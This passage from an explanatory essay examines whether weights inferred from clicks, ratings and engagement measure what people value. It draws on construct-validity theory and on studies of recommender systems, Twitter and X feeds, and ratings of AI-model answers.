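Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose that posts that appeal to system 1 also tend to be more enjoyable for system 2, so that v is 2 + p. The net benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls to zero when p reaches about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until p reaches about 0.55. It can also mislead even when system 1 plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention when one short video would have taught them as much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of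 it has about the same value.

A small survey could supply what the session data lack. If users say they want to see five posts but see eight, the three extra posts equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. This depends on users knowing, and admitting, how long they want to stay.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to train the algorithm. For example, a listener who wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer has to refuse songs they would enjoy now to get calm music later. In Shirali's model, this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and the others end up with whatever keeps them engaged longest. A refusal can therefore be an attempt to improve later recommendations rather than a sign of dislike. Users need to look much less far ahead if they can send a signal that takes even slight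 effort, such as an extra click that brings no direct benefit.

Both papers are theoretical, so they show what engagement data can fail to reveal, but not how often this happens. They also assume that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Many people would accept that assumption about potato chips, but session records could not establish that it is true.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

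Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about this kind of assumption. A version of it already applies to the logit model. The earlier weight of 1.0 for civil tone, calculated from a 73.1 percent share of choices, depends on the assumption that people tend to choose what attracts them. If civil tone instead had a weight of −1.0 and members tended to choose what they like less, the model would also predict 73.1 percent, and it would match the first model on every other screen.

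Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

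Even an observer who has all the data on a person's behavior can't determine the person's reward function from that data alone. Any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a planner that produces the same behavior no matter what the person wants.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

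- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants nothing, and acts this way anyway.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of the three absurd explanations is barely longer than a description of the behavior itself. No explanation can be much shorter, since every explanation has to reproduce the behavior. A sensible account has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Given a reasonable choice of programming language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, and that reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible account gives another that is about as simple. They only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, but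 their argument is persuasive.

In their less absurd poker example, Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with an unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Either motive would lead a competent player to call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

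To choose between such explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Several are available:

- **People are rational apart from random noise.** This is the logit model's assumption. It fails when errors are systematic, because the model interprets a repeated mistake as a preference.
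- **People have particular known biases.** Researchers have estimated preferences together with a tendency to plan too few steps ahead or to overweight the present. They have to decide in advance which biases to include.
- **One behavior has a known meaning.** Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody who clicks "See less often" values the tweet.
- **The process behind a choice is informative.** If Alice were a program, her code might reveal whether she was estimating her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the observer must assume that the variables in the code mean what their names suggest.

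People's own accounts of what they want can also be evidence of their values, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their values. They also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. An analyst who compares groups across cultures may therefore build one culture's idea of what counts as a mistake into the measurement.

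Inference is still possible. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and errors, so they must share many normative assumptions. For example, nobody seriously believes that Eastfield's members hate civility and keep opening civil posts by accident. The problem is serious when plausible assumptions give different answers. A member who opens every furious post about the school closure may enjoy the anger, feel a duty to stay informed, or wish they could stop.

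### Fast choices and attitudes toward other groups

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) expected people to favor members of their own group more when choosing quickly. They therefore expected an algorithm trained on quick choices to learn more bias than its users would endorse.

In Agan and colleagues' first experiment, 981 Americans recruited online each chose four films to watch from a list of recommendations. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly attached recommenders' names that signaled race and gender, so a name carried no information about the film. In half the conditions, participants were put under pressure with a five-minute limit and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The other participants had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

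Participants picked about 18 percent of the films recommended by members of other groups. Under time pressure, they picked films recommended by their own group 3.1 percentage points more often. Without time pressure, the advantage was 1.4 points according to the text and 0.9 according to the regression table, and the 0.9 figure isn't statistically significant. The estimated effect of time pressure in the regression was 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

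In a second experiment, with 753 white men, haste did not increase bias in the participants' choices. The men favored their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The experimental evidence that haste has this effect therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

Agan and colleagues also trained recommendation algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices placed films from a person's own group 2.7 positions above the others, compared with about 1 position for unrushed choices. The figures for the second experiment were 3.3 and 1.9, even though the men's own choices showed no clear bias. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which removes the noise in individual choices. But averaging doesn't remove a difference that arose by chance in the training data. An algorithm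 that learns such a difference applies it to every prediction, which makes the difference look precisely measured. If this happened on a real platform, the rankings would still put other groups' posts at a disadvantage, but they would be poor evidence of what users think of those groups.

After the laboratory work, researchers audited Facebook, a working platform. As 662 US users shared their screens, researchers recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed and asked the users to rate each post that came from a person, from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). For 436 of these users, they also recorded the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know, which proposes new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more about friend suggestions than about posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

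| Audit | Groups defined by | News Feed: advantage of own group | Friend suggestions: advantage of own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 662 users (436 for suggestions) | Race | 1.19 positions (standard error 0.21) | −0.24 positions (standard error 0.22) |
| India, 200 users | Religion, Hindu or Muslim | 1.11 positions (standard error 0.40) | About 0.2 positions, not significant |

The News Feed figures compare posts that users said they equally wanted to see. In the US audit, the advantage linked to the race of the post's author was 1.19 positions in a list of 60. That is about 70 percent of the 1.69 positions linked to a one-standard-deviation rise in a user's rating, which is a substantial difference in how much the user wanted to see the post. For US friend suggestions, the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 positions. The Indian data are much less precise, and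 an advantage as large as 0.84 positions remains possible.

Agan and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the two features differ in more than speed. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was rather than how much they wanted the suggestion, so the two columns adjust for different things. News Feed may also draw on a long history with each friend. Users may interact more with certain friends because they went to school together, and school friends are often of the same race. Agan and colleagues did check that the result held for posts by people outside the user's family.

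The users' own ratings showed no clear preference for posts by their own group, though users may have hidden one. Agan and colleagues consider this unlikely because they didn't tell users that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 users they asked guessed its purpose. They also argue that a wish to look good should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too. That argument is weaker, since people have little reason to lie about whether they recognize a name.

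Behavior looked more biased than the ratings. For 102 US users, 60 percent of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on came from their own racial group, compared with 45 percent of the posts that users in the audit rated highest. But their own group also wrote 60 percent of all the posts by people that the audit recorded, so the reactions may partly reflect which posts users were shown.

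Suppose the forum analyst finds a positive weight on "author belongs to the member's own group". If the weight was estimated from fast clicks, it could combine a considered preference, a reflex that members would disown, and the effects of earlier rankings. In a third experiment, again with white men, Agan and colleagues ordered the films with a biased algorithm instead of at random, and the advantage for the men's own group grew by 3.5 points. A recommender also pools data across people, so the reflexes of some members can become predictions about all of them. Calling the weight "Eastfield's attitude toward outsiders" would attribute to members an attitude that many of them may not hold.

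Agan and colleagues suggest two corrections. A platform could ask users to rate a small sample of posts, learn which kinds of posts people click more or less often than their ratings predict, and adjust its rankings accordingly. Or it could compare a fast behavior, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as commenting, and extrapolate from the difference. Both corrections assume that a slower response is closer to what the person really wants. That assumption is risky for attitudes toward race or religion, because people with time to think can also work out which answer is acceptable.

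## What evidence would show that a weight measures a value?

An analyst who doubts Eastfield's 0.7 weight on civility will probably start by checking whether a model fitted to March's clicks also predicts April's. This test is useful because a weight that predicts nothing isn't worth interpreting, but good predictions don't show that civility attracts members. If the civil posts are nearly always the grammatical ones, a model that uses only grammar will predict almost as well.

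Psychologists ran into this problem with tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation and a description of the study are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to rule out other explanations. For example, the test could measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail.

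Predicting clicks from clicks is even weaker evidence, because it compares a behavior with itself. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Successfully predicting April's clicks from earlier clicks is therefore mostly evidence of reliability.

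### A network of expected relations

No single behavior would settle how much a person cares about civility. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases like this, where a tester has no accepted outside criterion to check a measure against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws can be rough and statistical, but some must lead to predictions that observations could contradict.

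Cronbach and Meehl continue their example with more invented results. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt a student's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career goals, which is equally important because it makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation for the scores.

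To build a similar network in Eastfield, the analyst would need to estimate a civility weight for each member, which takes many clicks per person. If these weights measure how much members value civility, members with high weights should insult others less in their own posts and report more abuse. They should also object when someone on their own side is rude, which is a demanding test of whether they hold civility as a standard. Their weights should correlate only weakly with how much they dislike typos.

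A failed prediction is hard to interpret. If members with high weights insult others as often as anyone else, the weight may be a poor measure of concern for civility, or people may hold others to a standard they don't apply to themselves. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that one unexpected correlation can't show whether one of the measures or the theory is wrong, but they don't allow a tester to keep explaining failures away. People also have to agree on what the construct means. If one analyst takes civility to mean polite wording and another takes it to mean not humiliating people, a high-weight member who enjoys politely worded contempt is evidence for the first analyst's measure and against the second's.

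Within the network, a new measure can become more trusted than the older one it was first checked against, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. They came to trust it more than touch because it gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points, and because a theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. A measure based on clicks could likewise become better than the survey that first supported it, but it would need a comparable record.

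Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, testers can tentatively infer that creativity accounts for at least 36 percent of that variation, which puts its share between 36 and 84 percent. By the same reasoning, if civility weights correlated 0.50 with dislike of typos, at least a quarter of their reliable variation would be irrelevant to civility.

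In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few researchers make such estimates and concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Others think the network itself is the problem. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, calls what psychologists usually have "nomological sketchwork", because their theories are too vague to give a term one definite meaning. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends moving away from these networks and separating the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test. The complaint about vagueness applies to forums, where nobody has a worked-out theory of how concern for civility affects what people open. The analyst can still test specific rival explanations, such as grammar, without such a theory.

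### Two values measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske point out that every score depends on both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method the tester uses. To separate the two effects, they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose the analyst estimates two weights for each Eastfield member, one for civil tone and one for posts that defend the town's traditions. The members also complete a survey about how much they care about civility and tradition. The correlations below are invented, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

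| | Civility, clicks | Tradition, clicks | Civility, survey | Tradition, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility, clicks | (0.73) | | | |
| Tradition, clicks | 0.68 | (0.73) | | |
| Civility, survey | 0.27 | 0.11 | (0.81) | |
| Tradition, survey | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.32 | (0.81) |

Each click measure correlates 0.27 with the survey measure of the same value, which is convergent evidence and not negligible. Each correlates less, at 0.11, with the survey measure of the other value. This is discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that a measure distinguishes its construct from others. However, Campbell and Fiske also want two measures of the same trait to agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. The click measures fail this test badly, since they correlate 0.68 with each other and only 0.27 with their survey counterparts. The last criterion is that the traits show the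 same pattern of correlations whatever the method, which can't be checked without at least a third value.

The click measures seem to agree too closely for the only reason to be that members who care about civility also tend to care about tradition. If clicks and surveys have nothing in common except the values, the table gives a rough correlation between the values themselves of 0.11 / 0.27, or about 0.4. Even perfect measures of the two values would then correlate only 0.4, so the click measures must share something else.

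The numbers in fact come from a simple model. Each value affects its click weight with a strength of 0.3 and its survey score with a strength of 0.9, and a clicking habit unrelated to either value affects both click weights with a strength of 0.8. The correlation between the two click measures is therefore

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68

The values contribute 0.04 and the habit contributes 0.64. An analyst with only the table would be less certain of this split. For example, if respondents' wish to look good raised the correlation between the two survey measures, the surveys would be worse measures, and the clicks better ones, than the model implies.

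The choice model itself can produce such a pattern, because its scale parameter shrinks all the weights of people who choose more randomly. If most members favor both civil and traditional posts, careful readers will get high weights on both and distracted readers will get low weights on both, even if they all have the same values. The analyst could test for this by adding an attribute unrelated to either value, such as whether a post has a photo. If members who favor photos also have high civility and tradition weights, the method is probably responsible.

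Measures of two different traits often correlate more strongly when they share a method than measures of the same trait do when their methods differ. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey that measured schoolchildren's traits by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test. The association measure of courtesy had a reliability of 0.28, which would lower its correlation with anything. Behavioral measures have the same problem. In Anderson's 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, while hunger on the wheel correlated 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box.

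The best data Campbell and Fiske found were ratings of 124 clinical psychology students, who had lived with their teammates for six days. For the traits with the strongest evidence of validity, such as assertiveness and talkativeness, the students' self-ratings correlated between 0.31 and 0.46 with their teammates' ratings. A correlation of 0.27 between clicks and a survey would therefore not be unusually low. The 0.68 is the more serious problem, and an analyst who checked only whether clicks agreed with the survey would miss it.

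Whether something counts as method or trait depends on the tester's purpose. A researcher studying attention might want to measure the difference between careful and distracted readers.

### Must the value cause the clicks?

All of this evidence is correlational. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

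The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same weight. Eastfield's older members might care more about civility and also prefer complete sentences after decades of reading newspapers. Civility weights could then correlate with survey answers, polite writing and most of the other things the network predicts, even if no one opened a post because it was civil. On the causal account, the weight wouldn't measure concern for civility, however well it fit the network. An analyst could discover this by comparing members of the same age, but would first have to think of age as a possible explanation.

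The requirement that the attribute exist can also be hard to meet. If conformity, benevolence and tolerance are separate motives for preferring civil posts, there may be no single "concern for civility" for the weight to measure. Operationalism, which defines a concept by the procedure that measures it, avoids this problem, but then the analyst's conclusion no longer implies anything about what guides the members' judgments. Defining a preference as a pattern in choices has the same drawback.

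Shepard (2016) objects that a simple definition doesn't guarantee wise science. That is true, but it doesn't show that the causal definition is wrong. The causal definition makes it clearer what it means for a weight to measure a value, but the analyst still needs a way to find out whether one does. Cronbach and Meehl suggest methods that can help, including experiments as well as correlations. For example, they suggest trying to change the attribute and checking whether the scores change too.

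A forum could randomly choose some members to read an account of people who left local politics because of abuse, then compare their civility weights over the next week with those of the other members. If the account made members care more about civility, their civility weights should rise and their weights for photos should stay the same. A rise would be good evidence of a causal link, unless the account also made members think someone was monitoring their clicks. If nothing changed, the weight might be invalid, or one account might not be enough to change a lasting value.

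### Five checks on a weight

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the different kinds of evidence into one judgment about whether an interpretation of a score, and any action based on it, is justified. Messick applies this to any summary of consistent behavior, including attributes of groups, so it covers weights estimated from clicks. A measure can leave out part of the construct ("construct underrepresentation") or pick up something else ("construct-irrelevant variance"). Eastfield's weight probably does both, since it leaves out how members treat one another and may include their preferences about grammar.

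The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* lists five kinds of evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations with other variables, and consequences. Milli and colleagues used this list to discuss their measure of whether a Twitter user valued a tweet, but they tested only its internal structure.

Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure covers the construct. The analyst should first check the labels, because software that marks a post as rude whenever it contains profanity will miss polite contempt. The analyst should then list the ways members could show concern for civility, including how they write, what they report and whether they apologize, and check how many of them affect the weight. Opening posts is only one of these ways, and a fairly minor one. Milli and colleagues conclude, about platforms in general, that no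 measure derived from behavior will capture a worthwhile notion of value unless users have rich enough ways to give feedback. They didn't test whether Twitter's were rich enough.

Response processes are the steps between reading the screen and clicking. The analyst could ask a few dozen members to think aloud as they browse, and record whether they mention tone. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know that position had affected their choice, so the analyst shouldn't rely on such reports alone. Messick also suggests tracking eye movements and response times, which could show, for instance, that members choose before they have read enough to notice the tone. Process evidence can also reveal that some groups face an obstacle unrelated to the construct. For example, members who read English as a second language may miss a sarcastic insult and open the post, which would make their civility weight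 too low.

Padilla, in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, observes that both sides of the dispute over causes have a reason to want this evidence. Milli and colleagues illustrate why it matters. People sometimes mark a tweet as a favorite to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favorite does not necessarily show that they value the tweet. Milli and colleagues relied instead on the "See less often" button, but they did not report a study of why people click it.

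An analyst would check internal structure by splitting civil tone into parts, such as avoiding insults, acknowledging an opponent's point and thanking people for corrections. If these all express one value, members who respond to one part should tend to respond to the others. The weights on these parts must also correlate more strongly with each other than with the weights on unrelated attributes such as photos, since a general habit of clicking would make all the weights correlate. Cronbach and Meehl warn that agreement among the parts of a test supports its validity only when the theory predicts that agreement.

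Milli and colleagues expected every behavior except opting out of notifications to raise the estimated probability of value above its starting point of 0.5. In the simplest version of their model, almost all the estimates were negative, and they reported these as zero. This was strong evidence against that version regardless of their expectations, because a probability can't be negative. The full model passed their checks. It estimated the probability of value at 0.91 for people who entered the app through a notification and then stayed active for a long time, and at 0.64 for people who stayed active as long after clicking on a notification when they were already in the app. Milli and colleagues find this difference sensible, because people who were already in the app may have stayed for other reasons.

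These results show that the full model is better than the alternatives tested, but not that it measures value. People also reply to, share and linger over tweets that absorb or infuriate them, so a measure of how absorbing a tweet was could pass many of the same checks.

Testing how the measure relates to other variables could help distinguish those explanations. Milli and colleagues suggest testing whether their measure predicts what users say they value in surveys, and whether it varies with the sex or race of a tweet's author. They report neither test. A difference by race would be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove the measure invalid, because users might really value some authors' tweets less. Following Campbell and Fiske, researchers could also ask users about something the measure is supposed to exclude, such as how hard it was to stop reading. If the measure predicted that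 answer better than it predicted whether users valued the tweet, it would probably be measuring absorption.

Consequences are the most disputed kind of evidence. Milli and colleagues would revise their measure if more users complained or quit after Twitter began to rank tweets by it, but they report no such trial. Messick counts harmful consequences against validity only when they result from something the measure omits or wrongly includes. If members leave Eastfield because the forum promotes tidy but condescending posts, the weight is measuring grammar instead of civility, and their leaving is evidence against it. But members might also leave because the forum promotes civil posts, which they do value, at the expense of urgent ones. In that case the weight could be accurate, and the mistake would be to rank posts by civility alone. Some measurement specialists would exclude consequences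 from validity, and neither of Borsboom and colleagues' two conditions involves them. Even on that view, the analyst would have good reason to recheck what the weight measures if many members left.

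## Do inferred weights agree with what people say they value?

Milli, Belli and Hardt suggested testing their Twitter measure against what users say they value but reported no such test. Other researchers have since compared stated priorities with clicks, replies, ratings and the settings people choose for their own feeds. Their results range from a moderate positive relation to a weak negative one, and seem to depend on the kind of behavior and how each study measured the attributes.

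The analyst in Eastfield can also measure agreement either across members or within each member. Agreement across members means that those who say they care more about civility than their neighbors also have higher civility weights. Agreement within a member means that the values this member ranks highest also get that member's highest weights. Suppose that everyone in Eastfield ranks kindness above wealth and opens more posts about kindness than about wealth. Each member's ranking will then match their clicks fairly well, even if the members who praise kindness most click no differently from the rest.

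### The lens model of judgment

People reading an AI's answer to a medical question usually can't tell directly whether it is accurate, so they infer its accuracy from cues they can see, such as its length, figures and headings. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond described judgment this way in 1955, in what researchers call the lens model. Several cues can suggest the same quality, and each can also suggest others. A person's stated priority ("I want accurate answers") concerns the quality they perceive, while an analyst's software usually measures the cues.

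Researchers who use the lens model estimate cue weights from repeated judgments and compare them with the weights people report. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, list three reasons the two may not match: people may not know what influences them, they may judge inconsistently, or the analyst may have measured cues that don't correspond to the quality people had in mind.

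The third problem can hide real agreement. Suppose Eastfield's members rate posts with stars. Members who say civility matters a lot rate posts they find civil 1.0 stars higher than other posts, and members who say it matters little rate them 0.2 stars higher. The analyst's software labels a post civil if it contains no profanity. Members find 55 percent of those posts civil, but also 45 percent of the others. Because these shares differ by only 10 percentage points, the estimated weights are 0.10 and 0.02 stars. The difference between the two kinds of member has shrunk from 0.8 stars to 0.08, which could easily disappear in a noisy sample. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that members don't act on their stated values.

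### Seven priorities and 29,347 rated answers

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models from late 2023. The behavior here is rating, which, unlike scrolling through a feed, requires people to evaluate every response.

The 1,396 participants lived in 35 countries. They first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for an AI model's responses to have attributes such as being "factual and informative". They then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these answers. They compared only answers to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the weights.

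Most participants rated most of the seven attributes as important. Average importance was about 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. The only attribute that scored much lower was reflecting the participant's own values, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which show how far each attribute scored above or below that person's average. They had to leave out 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same score.

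They then measured each attribute in three ways:

- **A text proxy** is one feature of the text that should resemble the attribute. For factuality, it was the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words.
- **A lens composite** combines 12 text features, including length, lists and refusals to answer. After each conversation, participants had rated their favorite answer on the seven attributes, and the features that best predicted those perceptions got the most weight.
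- **A model profile** is the average of how other participants perceived a model's answers on that attribute. Every answer from the same model gets the same score.

Chen and colleagues built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so no participant's perceptions contributed to the measure used for that participant. They also adjusted the profiles by removing the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities predicted.

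The table gives the results from a single model that included all three measures. Each number is the change in an attribute's weight, in rating points, when a person places that attribute one standard deviation higher among their own priorities.

| Attribute | Text proxy used | Text proxy | Lens composite | Model profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
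| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented dialogue | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Factuality | Figures and capitalized words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Range of viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Cautions and caveats | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the participant's message | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
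| **Average (standard error)** | | **0.00 (0.09)** | **0.33 (0.14)** | **0.85 (0.23)** |

For the same people and the same ratings, an analyst with only the text proxies would report that stated priorities had nothing to do with ratings, while an analyst with the profiles would report that people do reward what they say they want.

The 0.85 is an effect in points on a 100-point scale, not a correlation. It is small compared with the 52 points that ratings spanned in a typical conversation.

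The difference between the profiles and the text proxies is fairly secure. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on resampled sets of participants, the 95 percent interval for that difference ran from 0.16 to 1.12. The lens composites did not differ significantly from either of the other measures, so the results do not establish 0.00, 0.33 and 0.85 as three distinct levels. Chen and colleagues planned the test of text proxies before analyzing the ratings but added the three-way comparison afterward.

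### Was the gap a fault of the measure?

The text proxies were poor measures of what participants perceived. The standardized association between figures and capitalized words and how factual people found an answer was only 0.01, and the association between cautions and how safe they found it was −0.01. An estimate of zero based on these proxies is therefore weak evidence about whether people who want factual answers reward the answers they find factual.

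Length was more strongly associated with perceived factuality (0.09). It was also the feature participants rewarded most in their ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more rating points, compared with 1.9 for lists and headings and −2.1 for refusals and disclaimers. The survey had not asked about any of these features. Some participants may have rewarded length because longer answers seemed more informative, which is what they had said they wanted, so the result does not necessarily show an unstated preference for length itself.

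A mismatch between the attributes and their proxies is therefore a plausible explanation of the gap, but several others remain open.

The profiles may have done better than the lens composites because averaging made them more reliable, and not because they were closer to what people meant by "factual" or "safe". A profile combines many people's perceptions of many answers, which cancels much of the noise. The lens composites were much noisier, and their correlations with the perceptions of people not used to build them were between 0.01 and 0.12.

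The profiles might also reflect general quality. They correlated 0.92 with one another on average, so if people found a model helpful, they nearly always found it fluent and factual too. Two tests by Chen and colleagues show that general quality can't be the whole explanation. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell from 0.93 (the figure for profiles tested without the other two measures) to −0.06. When they removed the quality that all seven profiles shared, the average was still clearly positive, at 0.29.

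Selection bias is harder to rule out, because participants described only the answer they rated highest. A model's safety profile therefore leaves out the answers people liked less, including any they disliked for being unsafe.

Participants may also not have fully understood their own judgments. Someone can know that they want factual answers without knowing that length makes an answer seem factual to them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know that position had affected their choice of stockings. People may also want different things in different conversations. Each standard deviation of length added 1.7 more points when the topic was controversial, and a single priority score can't represent that difference.

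Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would vary the attributes and the concrete features of answers independently, and ask people about both before they rated anything.

### Asking about the feature itself

In comments written after their conversations, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests agreed with the ratings much better than the seven priorities did. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would have a weight on length 3.5 points per standard deviation lower than someone who had made no such requests, a large difference given the average of 5.6. Relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length.

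The software that coded the comments caught only about a fifth of the requests, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Requests were also unrelated to the weight on length in the same conversation, which is odd if they express a lasting preference. Still, the finding suggests that an analyst checking a weight on length should ask people about length rather than about being "informative".

Personal information did little to help predict which answers individuals would prefer. A model that ignored personal differences put 65.8 percent of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding stated priorities didn't detectably improve it, and the most helpful personal information raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better model that also ignored personal differences raised accuracy by 1.11 points. Personal information helped so little partly because six conversations are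 too few to estimate one person's weights well. Stated priorities can therefore agree with ratings on average but barely help predict which answer a given person will prefer.

### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted to see

In PRISM, every participant read the answers they rated, but on a platform, an algorithm trained on past engagement first decides what people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that users said they wanted. The study measured engagement only indirectly, because it examined what the algorithm selected and not what each user clicked.

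In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users each saw the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets appeared in random order, and for each one, the users said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm's timeline than with the chronological one. If time spent reveals preference, users clearly prefer the algorithm's choices. When asked, users reported a much weaker preference for them, of 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological timeline's. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. These averages can't show how many users had a large gap between what engaged them and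 what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. The new timeline contained less anger and less hostility between political sides, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The result therefore may not show that people value civility more than their engagement suggests. Someone who wants fewer insults aimed at their own party may not care about civility in general, so a stated preference can be as misleading about values as a click.

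Milli and colleagues contrast this with the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, where users' ratings showed no clear preference for posts by their own racial group. They suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly considered and not just reflexive.

### Values and engagement on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users directly about their values, whereas the questions in the Twitter audit were about tweets. They recruited 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. The users completed a questionnaire on 19 values from Schwartz's revised theory and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values expressed in each post.

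Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by their importance to each user and compared that ranking with others, such as one based on how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the user followed. The average rank correlation for followed accounts was 0.30, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. People therefore tend to follow accounts that express values they say they hold.

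By contrast, Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to select a post from those same accounts for the "For You" feed, and this ranking correlated −0.15 with users' own values on average. The algorithm was more likely to show posts about rule-following, social order and tradition, and less likely to show posts about caring for others. The table shows the difference between the parties.

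| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study again found a negative figure for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the parties than for the claim that the feed conflicts with Republicans' values.

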